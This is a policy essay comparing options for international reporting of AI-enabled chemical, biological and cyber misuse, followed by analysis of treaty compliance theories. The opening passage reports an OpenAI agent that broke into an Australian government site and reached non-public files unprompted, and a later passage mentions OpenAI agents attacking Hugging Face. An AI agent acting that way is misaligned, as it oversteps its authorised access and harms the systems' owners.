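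Companies do have trouble finding the right government contact. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government website and reached files that were not public, according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. OpenAI told the Australian government months later, in a message to a general email address, according to 444's *A nagy AI-cégek figyelmeztették a világ vezetői hatalmait* (2026) ("The big AI companies warned the world's leading powers"). This was not misuse, because nobody had ordered the agent to break in, but OpenAI would have needed the same contact after a deliberate attack. Marenia would be harder to reach than Australia, which is a close American ally with a well-known cyber agency.

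The table compares the options as they stood in early December 2026.

| | OPCW, BWC and 1540 Committee | New UN framework or agency | Network of national AI institutes | A few states and developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Nearly every state is in the two treaties; the committee has 15 members | Open to every UN member | Ten founding members, including the EU | Whoever signs |
| Mandate | Chemical and biological weapons, not cyber | Still to negotiate | Measuring and testing models | Whatever the signatories agree |
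| Who may report | States | States, and developers if members allow it | Developers, to the institute that tests their models | Any signatory |
| Decision rule | OPCW: two-thirds vote if consensus fails. The other two: consensus | The General Assembly can create a body by vote; a treaty binds only states that join it | Agreement among institutes, each under its own government | Agreement among signatories |
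| Funding | Members' dues for the treaties; UN budget and donors for the committee | UN budget or donors; nobody has pledged money | Each government pays for its own institute | Signatories bear their own costs |
| Staff skills | Chemists, inspectors and lawyers; few AI specialists | None yet; could hire for all three fields | AI testers, some with biological or cyber expertise | Companies' investigators and national cyber agencies |
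| A developer's route | Through its government | A direct desk, or through its government | Existing testing agreements | Direct, if it has signed |

### New tasks for the existing bodies

Using existing bodies would save years of negotiation. The OPCW already has chemists, laboratories and rules on confidentiality, and its members can give it a new task without unanimity.

Sofi proposes building on this expertise. Developers would have to let a qualified outside body review their tests of whether a model helps with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They would also have formal, lasting channels to institutions such as the OPCW, and the rules would apply to the whole industry. Some companies are already hiring people who could run their side of such a channel. Anthropic advertised for a policy manager for chemical weapons and high-yield explosives with at least five years'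 experience in defence against such weapons, and OpenAI reportedly advertised a similar post. Sofi compares these specialists to verification officers, except that they have no duty to share their findings with the OPCW, and commercial considerations can override their advice.

If a developer tests whether a new model can plan the synthesis of a nerve agent, OPCW chemists could judge whether the test covered the difficult steps or only those found in textbooks. They should probably read the model's answers at the developer's office and keep no copies. Because the review would take place before release, it would not need staff on duty at night, which makes it a better fit for the OPCW than handling urgent alerts.

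The voluntary part of this plan could start without any new law. The OPCW already meets regularly with the chemical industry's international association, and it could offer AI developers the same regular meetings and a named officer to call. The compulsory part would need legislation where the developers are based, mostly the United States and China. Sofi also does not say who would judge the biological tests. The OPCW could judge those for toxins such as ricin, which its own treaty and the BWC both ban, but viruses and bacteria fall outside its treaty, and the BWC's handful of staff could not do the work.

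The main objection to relying on these three bodies is that they are separate and none deals with hacking. A government that wanted to add AI to all their mandates would have to get agreement in each one, and a single member could block the change in the BWC or the 1540 Committee.

In the cyber case, the developer would get no help from any of the three. The UN directory of cyber contacts would be more useful, but it connects governments, so the developer would first have to persuade an American official to use it.

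A report of the biological case would travel slowly. The developer would tell the US government, which would tell its diplomats in Geneva, who would tell the BWC's support unit. The unit would tell Marenia's diplomats, who would tell their foreign ministry, which would tell the police. If each of these six transfers took half a working day, a report sent on Friday morning would reach the police on Tuesday evening. By then, diplomats would probably have reduced it to a summary that left out the questions a virologist would need to see. The 1540 Committee's mandate fits the case better, since the user is a non-state actor, but the committee also deals with governments.

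### The Security Council meeting of 23 September 2026

France convened a high-level Security Council meeting on AI during the UN General Assembly's annual gathering of leaders. AI company executives asked for more international institutions and procedures than the United States would accept.

Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed narrow agreements that all countries can support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also proposed ways to assess the most capable models and verify commitments, as well as common testing standards and a system for countries to notify one another of AI incidents that matter to global security.

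OpenAI's Sam Altman asked for fast, accurate reporting and classification of incidents, and for secure channels for governments, operators of critical infrastructure and technical experts to share information about new threats. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, wanted a common definition of an incident and a shared way to report one. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents had attacked in July, suggested making companies share full traces, the step-by-step records of what an agent did. Traces would help defenders a great deal, but a full trace of a successful attack would also show others how to carry one out.

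The United States opposed a global regulator. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, told the Council it should concentrate on "sharing best practices to build domestic capacity", The Indian Express reported. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for better regulatory frameworks, emergency response and cross-border cooperation. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said governments could not leave public protection to technology companies, and the French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, wanted an international framework to regulate AI, according to Hürriyet Daily News (2026). The meeting ended without an agreement, the Polish broadcaster RMF FM reported on RMF24 in *Bez porozumienia ws. AI na szczycie ONZ* ("No agreement on AI at the UN summit").

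An assistance and reporting body could fit between the American and Chinese positions. It would not regulate anyone, and much of its work would be the capacity-building that Kratsios favours and the emergency response that Fu asked for. But the American objection goes beyond regulation. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026) told governments in February that putting their people first did not mean joining international efforts that were "purely symbolic or a sacrifice of national self-determination". The United States could dismiss a voluntary body as symbolic, but making it compulsory to avoid that criticism would raise the objection about self-determination. The body could probably best answer these objections by offering a practical service that American companies or agencies wanted to use.

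### Guterres's Bridgetown call

Two months later, at the close of the Bridgetown summit on 23 November, Secretary-General António Guterres called for a multilateral framework for managing AI risks. It would have six parts, according to Noroeste's *Guterres advierte que la IA traerá un cambio histórico de poder* ("Guterres warns that AI will bring a historic shift of power"):

- shared safety measures
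- common approaches to testing
- clear safeguards and standards
- basic transparency requirements
- independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models
- support so that every country can put all this into practice

Reporting falls mainly under transparency. Guterres said that openness about serious incidents and near misses would help countries learn from one another, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Near misses would include foiled plots. But the outline names no office to receive reports and sets no deadlines.

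The closing declaration is a political appeal by the hosts, with no firm promises of money, as Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* ("The biggest transfer of power in human history") explains. It is not a treaty, and Guterres did not ask for one. The organisers wanted common principles that states could adapt to their own systems, according to *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi* ("Humanity must keep control of its own world"), a report by the Romanian agency Mediafax. The timetable is also loose. In one statement Guterres asked states to develop the framework "within the next year", as Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* reports, but in another he asked them only to begin discussions.

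Barbados co-hosted the summit and backs the call. More than 250 people took part, but Berliner Zeitung could not establish which governments would formally endorse the call and found no evidence of a commitment from Washington or Beijing. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to find supporters. At the General Assembly in September, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, up from three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026), but a government can raise concerns in a speech without agreeing to pay for a duty officer.

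The case for a UN framework is that Marenia would belong to it. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, complained in Bridgetown that small states often have no say in rules that affect them. When asked, she agreed that an AI laboratory should pay if its agent hacked a bank in Barbados, and that the government should be able to cut off a model in an emergency. A smaller group of countries with large AI companies is unlikely to support either idea.

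A well-designed UN body could also be fast. If it had a duty desk that developers could call directly, each of the two cases would need only three transfers: from the developer to the desk, from the desk to Marenia's national contact point, and from there to the hospital or the police. The desk would need permission to warn one member without telling the other 192, or the developer would leave out the useful details. An American company might have to omit the user's messages anyway, because American law limits disclosures abroad.

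Governments might well refuse to let companies report directly. Many would want to see a report before it went abroad, which would make the route nearly as long as the one through Geneva. The UN has moved cautiously on AI. Its scientific panel has 40 experts from 37 countries and makes no policy recommendations, according to Mila, the research institute that Bengio founded. Semafor's *UN Security Council meets to discuss AI risks* (2025) reports that a researcher at Chatham House, a British think tank, called the panel and a yearly dialogue on AI "mostly powerless" when the General Assembly created them in August 2025. A desk that relied on the UN's regular budget could also run short of money whenever the United States or China paid late, because the two countries owe about 42% of that budget between them.

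### Comparisons with the International Atomic Energy Agency

Some governments want a stronger institution than Guterres described. The 22 leaders who wanted governments to share incident reports also asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold. They made the request in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published two days before the Council met. InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026) ("22 countries seek international oversight of AI under human control") reports that Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, said he would personally like a body similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) within the UN, but left the form open to avoid losing governments wary of the UN. Norway's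 prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, hoped for more from the G7 and G20, which are smaller and more focused.

People who compare AI oversight with the IAEA usually have its inspectors in mind. The inspectors check that states have not diverted nuclear material to weapons, which is possible because uranium and plutonium are scarce, hard to make and can be weighed. If a country declares ten tonnes of uranium fuel and the inspectors find nine, the country has to explain the difference. But a thief can copy an AI model's weights and leave the original in place, so counting files would not reveal the theft. Inspectors could count the large data centres where developers train models, which might help with an agreement on training, but people can misuse a finished model without one.

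The IAEA's less famous work on incident reporting and emergency assistance is closer to what a body for AI-enabled misuse would do. Since the 1990s the agency has run a database to which more than 140 states voluntarily report lost, stolen or smuggled nuclear and radioactive material. They have reported more than 4,000 incidents, most of them unconnected with any plan for an attack. Only five months after the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986, governments adopted two treaties under the agency, one on early notification of nuclear accidents and one on emergency assistance. The agency passes on notifications and matches requests for help with offers.

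AI misuse is harder for other countries to detect than a nuclear accident, because nobody in Marenia can detect a conversation on a server in California. A nuclear accident is hard to conceal because neighbouring countries can measure the fallout. The Soviet Union acknowledged the Chernobyl accident only after detectors at a Swedish power station had picked up the radiation.

The agency also took more than three years to set up, from President Eisenhower's proposal in December 1953 to its opening in July 1957, even though both the United States and the Soviet Union ended up supporting it. On the day before the Council's September meeting, President Trump told the General Assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. An AI agency with inspectors therefore looks unlikely for now. A notification system like the one of 1986 would be easier to agree on, though it too might come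 only after a disaster.

### The network of national AI institutes

Several governments already employ people who could assess the biological case. In November 2024, institutes and offices from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States formed what is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members test models together and compare methods. In one exercise in 2025, they tried the same kinds of harmful request in ten languages, including Kiswahili and Telugu, and found that safeguards tended to be slightly weaker in languages other than English.

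The reason to choose this network is its expertise. Britain's institute has had about £66 million a year, not far below the OPCW's budget, and employs specialists in both cyber attacks and biological weapons. Anthropic and OpenAI also trust the British and American institutes enough to have given both of them access to models before release. In 2025, the two companies described fixing flaws that the institutes had found in their safeguards. A developer that already has a secure line to such an institute could use that line to report a suspicious user.

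In the biological case, an institute's virologist might read the conversations the same day and say whether the user was stuck on a problem that only an experienced person would reach. No other design offers that so quickly. But the institute could not search a freezer or ring the Marenian police with any authority. It would have to pass the case to American law enforcement, which would contact Marenia. The Marenian police would receive the virologist's opinion along with the warning, unless someone had removed the opinion on the way. The case would go through four transfers, and the one across the border would be slow.

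The cyber case would gain less, because the hospital needs a list of the systems the agent touched, and the developer can supply that itself. Involving an institute that tests models during office hours would add a step and, at two in the morning, probably a delay of several hours.

The network has no mandate for any of this. Its members test models, and they would need new instructions from their governments to receive incident reports. Some might not want that role, because a company may show its tester less if it expects the tester to pass on damaging news. The membership is also narrow. China is not a founding member, Kenya is the only African founder, and a country without an institute has nobody to send. The institutes are not independent of their governments. In 2025 the Trump administration renamed the American institute and shifted its focus towards standards, national security and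 competition with foreign AI, and another administration could redirect it again.

The network may be more useful as a place for other bodies to send technical questions. The signatories of a November 2026 declaration in Paris gave it roughly that role, recognising that it could make test methods and results easier to compare and make them available to countries in different regions.

### A few states and developers

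That declaration comes closest to a working example of a small group. Leaders and company executives agreed it on 9 November at a meeting hosted by President Macron. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and Britain) and nine companies, including Anthropic, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Two weeks later Macron spoke of 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders, according to dpa-AFX, perhaps because more people had signed by then.

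The signatories promised to work on a common way of evaluating the most capable models, with particular attention to cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse. They would publish non-sensitive results in a standard format. They also committed to sharing information and giving early warning, and recognised the value of prompt reports on serious cyber incidents, loss of control and "other material precursor signals of serious harm". A foiled plot is a precursor signal, so on paper the declaration covers the laptop case, which the European and Californian laws do not cover.

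A group like this can move quickly because the companies are members. In the other designs, a developer can take part as a guest at most, and usually has to find a government to represent it. In this group, the developer in the cyber case could tell several national cyber agencies and its main competitors within the hour, and a competitor could check whether the same customer also had an account with it. Members who know one another would probably also share more detail than they would with 193 governments.

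So far, though, the signatories have agreed only to explore whether a "cooperation mechanism" would help. There is no duty desk, deadline or list of telephone numbers. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French AI safety group CeSIA thinks the declaration is too weak, and notes that it contains no shared limits on risk. Macron has since argued that companies should have to accept the declaration's principles to gain access to markets, which would make it closer to an enforceable rule.

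Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, seems to want more than the declaration provides. *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, a Toda Peace Institute critique of his proposals, says he believes that transparency is no longer enough and that regulators should test the most capable models as they do aircraft, and ground those that fail.

The bigger weakness is that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, as Stanciuc reports, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined the discussion. If the customer who got into the hospital's computers had been using Google's model, the group might not have heard about it. The US–China channel would include those two governments but no one else. Sierra Leone is the only low-income country on the Dutch government's list.

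Marenia is not on it either. In the cyber case, a member's cyber agency would have to think of calling Marenia's response team as a favour, and then find the number. In the biological case, an American company whose own government had not signed would be telling the British or French government about a user in a third country. Those governments might reasonably treat the report as intelligence and keep it while they investigated. The police in Marenia, the only people able to open the freezer, could be the last to hear.

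### Whether one body should cover all three fields

A developer would find a single body much easier to deal with. One team usually watches for every kind of misuse, and its members should not have to work out in the middle of the night whether ricin belongs to the OPCW or the BWC. Marenia has the same reason to prefer one body, since a single duty officer there takes every call. Some attacks would also combine different kinds of misuse. For example, someone might hack into a laboratory's ordering system to buy DNA under its name.

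After that first call, the fields have little in common. Warnings about intrusions should spread quickly and widely, while dangerous biological findings should not. Staff in each field need different training. Governments that would help one another stop a nerve agent attack also routinely break into one another's networks. If one council oversaw all three fields, a disagreement about hacking could delay the delivery of antidotes, much as the dispute over Iran sanctions has left the 1540 Committee without a chair.

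A single desk that receives reports and passes them to separate specialists seems best. It would send reports of intrusions to national response teams, reports of suspected nerve agents to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, and reports of unexplained illness to the World Health Organization. When it needed a conversation with an AI system reviewed, it would ask an AI institute. The desk could be small, since keeping one seat filled around the clock takes about five people, allowing for holidays and illness, and two seats take about ten.

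The Paris signatories could open such a desk sooner than the UN, provided they agreed to warn any country in danger, member or not. The UN could take it over later if enough governments wanted that. The desk could use Interpol for police matters, since its secure network already connects forces in 196 countries. But some governments have used Interpol's notices to pursue dissidents abroad, so the desk should be more cautious about sharing a suspect's name than about sharing a warning that a hospital is under threat.

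OpenAI and Anthropic would probably still contact the US government before any such desk, since the White House has told AI companies to disclose incidents immediately. The members would therefore need the US government to agree that a company may warn a victim abroad without waiting for permission. Otherwise, the hospital's technicians might not learn about the intruder until US officials had started work for the day.

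## Whether states comply without enforcement

No one running such a desk could make a government use it. Marenia's police would have to open the freezer, its foreign ministry might have to admit that the university guarded its samples badly, and the US government would have to let a company's warning through. Governments may do these things anyway, because they want to or because they have promised to. In *On Compliance* (1993), Abram and Antonia Chayes, two American scholars who had held senior government posts, made the best-known case for expecting this. They treat most broken commitments as problems for a treaty's members to solve together, a view other scholars call the managerial theory. The rival enforcement theory holds that states keep burdensome promises only if breaking them would be worse for them.

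Applied to AI-enabled misuse, the managerial argument has five premises:

1. Most states want to stop terrorists and criminals from carrying out chemical, biological and cyber attacks.
2. A state that fails to do its part usually lacks the means or is unsure what the rules require.
3. Reports reveal what is missing.
4. Outside help can supply it.
5. Threats would add little and would drive some states away.

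If all five are true, a body that cannot punish anyone can still get most states to do most of what they have promised.

### The argument, premise by premise

The first premise, about non-state actors, is an addition to the Chayeses' argument, which concerns treaties in general. They assume more broadly that states tend to keep their commitments, and they give three reasons. Officials have no time to reconsider every rule, so they follow the existing ones. Governments negotiate treaties to suit their own interests, and most officials feel some obligation to obey the law. The Chayeses concede that nobody can prove the assumption, and ask how one would weigh Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. The narrower premise about non-state actors is easier to accept, because hardly any government wants a nerve gas attack in its own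 capital. It is weaker for hacking, since a gang that steals only from foreigners may do its own government no harm.

For the second premise, the Chayeses name vague wording, lack of capacity, and the time that change takes as common causes of failure. Resolution 1540 is vaguely worded. It calls for "appropriate" and "effective" laws, and the Stimson Center points out that countries differ in what they consider appropriate. In 2011 the Security Council asked the 1540 Committee to consider writing a technical guide, but the committee did not approve its first one until 2025.

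Rich countries can also lack the capacity to comply. UN inspectors found in the early 1990s that Iraq's nuclear weapons programme had drawn on suppliers in the United States and West Germany, whose governments were trying to prevent such exports. A government may be just as unable to stop a determined customer of an AI company from misusing the company's models.

However, the second premise does not hold for every treaty. The 1999 Gothenburg Protocol on air pollution is clearly worded and gave its members enough time to prepare, but some still broke it, and members with more political capacity complied no better than the others.

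The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, supports the third and fourth premises. Four years after governments signed it, only about half the members had fully reported their yearly consumption of CFCs, the best known of these chemicals. The other members appointed experts to find out why. The experts concluded that most of the countries with incomplete reports were developing countries that could not collect the data without technical help. The treaty's staff and members then worked to fix this, with some success. A missing report can therefore be useful information if somebody follows it up.

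On the fifth premise, the Chayeses argue that sanctions are expensive, hard to organise and of doubtful effect. Their later book, quoted in *Paths to Compliance* (Tallberg 2002), describes the power to impose them as "rarely granted by treaty, rarely used when granted". One of their examples is the radar station the Soviet Union built at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. A 1972 treaty allowed such radars only on the edge of a country's territory, and this one was about 700 kilometres inside. The United States complained for years but stayed in the treaty, and the Soviet government eventually admitted the breach and agreed to remove the station. This is only partly an example of patience, though, because the United States had also made progress on future arms agreements conditional on resolving the radar dispute.

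The Chayeses expect some noncompliance with treaties, which they compare to a speed limit that works tolerably well even if the average driver goes ten miles an hour over it. The comparison suits yearly reports, since it does little harm if a tenth of them arrive late, but it suits dangerous pathogens much less well, because a group that wants one needs only a single badly guarded laboratory.

### The reply that the promises were easy

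Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, accept that states mostly comply and rarely face penalties, but dispute that this shows enforcement is unnecessary. States may comply because their treaties require little of them, just as a school orchestra that stops rehearsing may make no more mistakes than before because it has switched to easier pieces. Governments also choose what they sign, and may avoid treaties they would be tempted to break.

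Downs and his co-authors measure the "depth" of a treaty by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. In their example, two countries would each charge a 100% tariff without an agreement. If they agree to cut tariffs by 5%, neither gains much by cheating, and the threat of suspending the deal for two rounds deters both. Larger cuts make cheating more tempting, so the threatened suspension must be longer. Even the threat of ending the deal forever cannot support a cut of more than about 37%.

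Most of what governments now report about weapons is shallow in this sense. Marenia can list its criminal laws in a few weeks of staff time, and it would have had those laws anyway. So the 185 first reports under Resolution 1540 are weak evidence of whether governments would do something harder, such as telling a rival that a pathogen had gone missing from a military laboratory.

Downs and colleagues also describe a demanding treaty that states broke on purpose, the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s, which limited the size of warships. Japan's cruiser *Atago* was 20% heavier than announced, and two American aircraft carriers weighed about 36,000 tons when the limit was 33,000. Some of the treaty's terms were vague, but the size limits were specific numbers, so misinterpretation does not explain the oversized ships. The United States failed to detect most of Japan's violations, and domestic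 politics held it back from responding to those it did know about.

This reply is convincing about what a high compliance rate can prove, but shallow commitments can be worth having. Promising to answer a telephone at night is a very modest commitment, and it could still save a hospital. The reply matters most for commitments that a government would have a strong reason to break.

### A small model

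Suppose keeping a commitment costs a state c and brings it a benefit b, such as safer hospitals. If the state breaks the commitment, others find out with probability q and impose a penalty F. The state complies when its own benefit plus the expected penalty is at least the cost, or b + qF ≥ c. Assistance worth a reduces the cost to c − a.

The table applies this to three invented states, with amounts in millions of dollars a year. The available assistance is worth 3. A state that breaks its commitment has a 10% chance of a penalty of 15, so the expected penalty is 1.5. Each of the last three columns compares what the state gains by complying, including any penalty it avoids, with what it pays.

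| State | Own benefit | Cost | Assistance only | Penalty only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willing but poor | 8 | 10 | 8 against 7: complies | 9.5 against 10: does not | 9.5 against 7: complies |
| Indifferent | 2 | 6 | 2 against 3: does not | 3.5 against 6: does not | 3.5 against 3: complies |
| Defiant | 0 | 40 | 0 against 37: does not | 1.5 against 40: does not | 1.5 against 37: does not |

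Assistance alone is enough only for the state that is willing to comply but poor. The indifferent state needs both assistance and the threat of a penalty. The defiant state would lose a lot by complying, because it would have to give up something it values, such as a secret weapons programme or an armed group that it uses against a neighbour. Getting it to comply without assistance would take an expected penalty of 40. With a 10% chance of detection, the penalty itself would have to be 400. If inspectors raised that chance to 50%, a penalty of 80 would be enough. Better detection can therefore make a much smaller penalty sufficient, but only if somebody is prepared to impose it.

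The formula overstates how well penalties work on the poor state. It implies that a large enough fine would make that state comply too, but a government with no chemists cannot train them in a month, whatever the threat, and paying the fine would leave it with less money for training.

In the model, threats can also drive a state away. With both assistance and a penalty, the indifferent state complies, but it gains 2 and loses 3, so it is worse off by 1 than if it had never joined. If joining is voluntary, it will stay out. Members can change this by penalizing outsiders as well. If the state would also lose 1.5 by staying out, joining and complying becomes its best option.

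A penalty influences a state's choice only if the state can avoid it by complying. In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The United States withdrew from the deal in 2018 and reimposed its sanctions, which Iran then faced whether or not it complied. Wasil and colleagues recount that Iran kept to the limits at first, as inspectors confirmed, but complied less as the sanctions grew heavier.

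In practice, an assistance body would not know which of the three kinds of state it was dealing with. Any of them could request a laboratory, and the defiant state would have good reason to pretend it lacked resources. Assistance can help tell them apart, because a state that still does nothing after receiving the lawyers and equipment it asked for can no longer claim that it lacks the means to comply. The body could test this at fairly low cost by delivering the help in stages and checking what the state did with each.

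### What is known about Resolution 1540

The evidence on Resolution 1540 fits the managerial theory but cannot confirm it. In 2020, 123 states had an official point of contact for the resolution. A survey described by the Stimson Center reached 105 of them and received 34 replies. Many of the officials who replied had difficulty with reporting and were unclear about their own role, which seems to reflect a lack of training more than defiance.

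But 34 replies cover little more than a quarter of the contact points, and the officials who answered were probably more conscientious than those who did not. An official whose government did not want to comply was unlikely to say so in a survey. The committee's matrix does not show whether states comply either, because it lists laws and not how governments apply them.

Resolution 1540 is also hard to evaluate statistically because it bound every state on the same day. Researchers who study a treaty can compare members with non-members, although the two groups usually differ in other ways. For Resolution 1540, they can only compare states that received more help with those that received less, and these groups may also differ in other ways because donors choose whom to help.

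### Reporting on torture

Human rights treaties provide better evidence on reporting alone, because the committees that review the reports cannot punish governments. *Do Self-Reporting Regimes Matter?* (Creamer and Simmons, 2019) covers 154 members of the UN Convention against Torture between 1988 and 2014. Members must report within a year of joining and then every four years. A committee of experts questions each government in person and publishes recommendations.

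Creamer and Simmons measured how well each state protects people from abuses such as torture and killings by the authorities, using a score on which zero is the average. They estimated how likely each state was to undergo a review in a given year from its wealth, institutions, past record and other factors. They then gave more weight to states whose behaviour was unlikely given these estimates, so that the comparison would depend less on what kind of state tends to report.

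A single review made almost no difference, but each additional review in a series was associated with a score about 0.235 higher two years later. For comparison, Argentina's score rose by 0.267 in a year when its new president was purging the leadership of the army and police. The effect is modest but worthwhile for a procedure with no penalties.

The apparent effect of reviews may also be partly an illusion, because the governments that keep attending may be the ones that already want to improve. Creamer and Simmons found that the result would no longer be statistically significant by the usual standard if reviewed states were already better by a little over 0.1 for reasons the data did not capture.

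Some states also fail to report. At the end of 2017, 25 of the convention's 162 members had never submitted a first report, and Somalia's was 26 years late. Among those that did report, democracies tended to admit their shortcomings, while autocracies often concealed theirs.

Creamer and Simmons think reporting works mainly by giving people at home something to use against their government. The committee typically receives more than five alternative accounts for each official report, many of them from campaign groups, and newspapers and members of parliament take up the committee's criticisms. In a later article, *The Proof is in the Process*, Creamer and Simmons identify three other ways reporting works: officials absorb the treaty's values, they learn to do their jobs better, and the law develops.

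A body for AI-enabled misuse could rely on learning but much less on public pressure, because it would have to keep many reports confidential and few people will protest over a missing rule on automated laboratories. However, it would mostly ask governments about crimes planned by others, which are less embarrassing to admit than torture by their own police.

In the UN's Universal Periodic Review, governments question one another about human rights. The review seems to lead some governments to set up ways of holding officials to account, but not to treat people any better. A government may change only what reviewers can see.

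### The ozone treaty's money and trade bans

The Montreal Protocol combined assistance with a penalty. In 1990 its members created a fund to pay developing countries' extra costs of giving up ozone-depleting chemicals. According to Chayes and Chayes, it was the first treaty under which members undertook to pay such costs on a significant scale. Members also had to stop trading in the chemicals with countries outside the treaty, so a country that stayed out risked losing its suppliers and customers. This is the penalty on outsiders that the indifferent state in the model needed. Every UN member has since joined, and they have phased out about 99% of the chemicals on the treaty's list.

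It is hard to tell how much of this success came from the fund, the trade bans or luck. Manufacturers were developing substitutes by the late 1980s, and Downs and colleagues cite economists who concluded that polluters were ready to make the early cuts in CFCs anyway. If so, the treaty was shallow at first, though its members later extended it to many more chemicals and to countries that had planned to use more of them.

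Even this treaty could not rely on national reports. In 2018, scientists announced that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, had been rising for several years, although governments had reported almost no production since 2010. Air samples later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities tightened their controls, and emissions fell again. The illegal producers seem to have been non-state actors, private firms that had escaped the government's notice. Outsiders discovered the production because the gas reached their instruments, as the fallout from Chernobyl had. They could not detect a conversation with an AI model this way.

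### Assistance and penalties together

The European Union has used both assistance and enforcement on its own members for decades. Tallberg describes the system as a ladder. On the lower rungs, the European Commission pays part of the cost of adjusting to new rules, gives new members extra time and publishes guidance on unclear laws. If it still suspects a breach, it sends the government a formal notice, then a legal opinion, and finally takes it to court. Since 1993 the court has also been able to fine governments that ignore its judgments.

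Few cases reached court, and fewer led to fines. Between 1978 and 2000 the Commission sent 15,577 formal notices to 12 member states. It followed up 5,900 of them (38%) with an opinion and took 1,737 (11%) to court. From 1997 to 2000 it proposed fines in 21 cases, ranging from €6,000 to €264,000 a day, and the court had to impose only one, on Greece for dumping waste in Crete. Tallberg concludes that assistance and penalties work best together.

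The figures are consistent with that conclusion but do not prove it. Many of the early cases were probably misunderstandings that a letter would have cleared up even if no court could enforce the rules. But money alone does not explain which states' cases went to court. The Commission took to court 5% of its cases against Portugal, one of the poorest members, compared with 13% of those against France and 16% of those against Belgium.

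Oil tankers are another example. From 1954 to 1978, governments tried to limit how much oil ships discharged at sea, with little success. They then required tankers to carry separate tanks for ballast water and let ports detain any ship without a certificate. A day's detention cost the owner about $20,000, and compliance became almost perfect. Downs and colleagues credit the penalty, but the new rule was also far easier to check, because an inspector can see a tank in port but not a discharge in mid-ocean. For AI-enabled misuse, governments could likewise ask for commitments that others can check, such as answering a telephone, instead of a general promise to be vigilant.

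Assistance and penalties can be combined in different ways. The Loop's *Not just carrots and sticks* summarises a comparison of major environmental cases, some before the EU's court and others before cooperative committees. In these cases, several approaches got states to meet their obligations, each under particular conditions.

An assistance and reporting body would have only the milder of the EU's enforcement measures, but it could still benefit from penalties that others control. If a state had turned down help and left a serious gap open, a bank might refuse it a loan, or a trading partner might restrict exports of laboratory equipment. But if a report can lead to such penalties, a government has more reason to leave things out. The body should therefore probably keep honest admissions from affecting donors' and trading partners' decisions, and publish only whether a state had reported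 and accepted help.

### The 2022 review of treaties

Steven Hoffman and colleagues made the broadest attempt to find out whether treaties work. In a ten-year project, they searched 11 databases and 24,096 records, according to their lead researcher's account for Democracy Without Borders. They found 224 studies that had measured the effects of treaties with statistics. Only about 82 reported their results in enough detail to combine, one of the researchers said in Nautilus' *Do international treaties work?* The team concluded in 2022 that treaties had mostly failed to produce their intended effects, except for agreements on trade and finance.

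The team also looked for features that governments could build into a treaty to make it work better, and only a means of enforcement showed promise. Poirier and Hoffman recommend it to policymakers on that basis in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*. The team's finding is the most direct evidence against relying on assistance alone. However, where treaties did have an effect, it seemed to come more from changes in what governments considered normal than from slow legal processes, as the Chayeses would have expected.

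There is good reason for caution in applying the result to weapons and AI. Governments may accept penalties mainly in treaties they already intend to keep, in which case they would have complied without the penalties. This is the same problem as in the orchestra example, except that here it would make enforcement look more effective than it is.

The success of trade treaties may also depend on the ability to retaliate in kind, which security agreements lack. Marenia can raise its own tariffs if a neighbour breaks a promise on tariffs, but it cannot sensibly respond to a neighbour's unguarded pathogens by leaving its own unguarded. It would have to retaliate in some unrelated way, which is harder to organise and easier to mistake for hostility.

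Chemical and biological attacks are also too rare for a study to detect an effect within a few years, as it can with trade flows, which change every month. The review is a strong reason not to assume that governments will behave differently because they have signed an agreement. It is weaker evidence against the usefulness of services that governments can use on the day they need them, such as a list of contacts or a team of chemists.

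### The Soviet biological programme

The Soviet Union helped to negotiate the Biological Weapons Convention, signed it in 1972 and then expanded its biological weapons programme. Much of the new work took place under Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian drug and vaccine enterprise. The whole programme employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. Western governments had suspicions but learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989.

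None of the Chayeses' three causes explains the Soviet violation. The treaty plainly forbids making biological weapons. The Soviet Union could have complied by not building the factories, but it expanded the programme in the years after it promised to stop. Its reports concealed the programme, and training would not have ended it.

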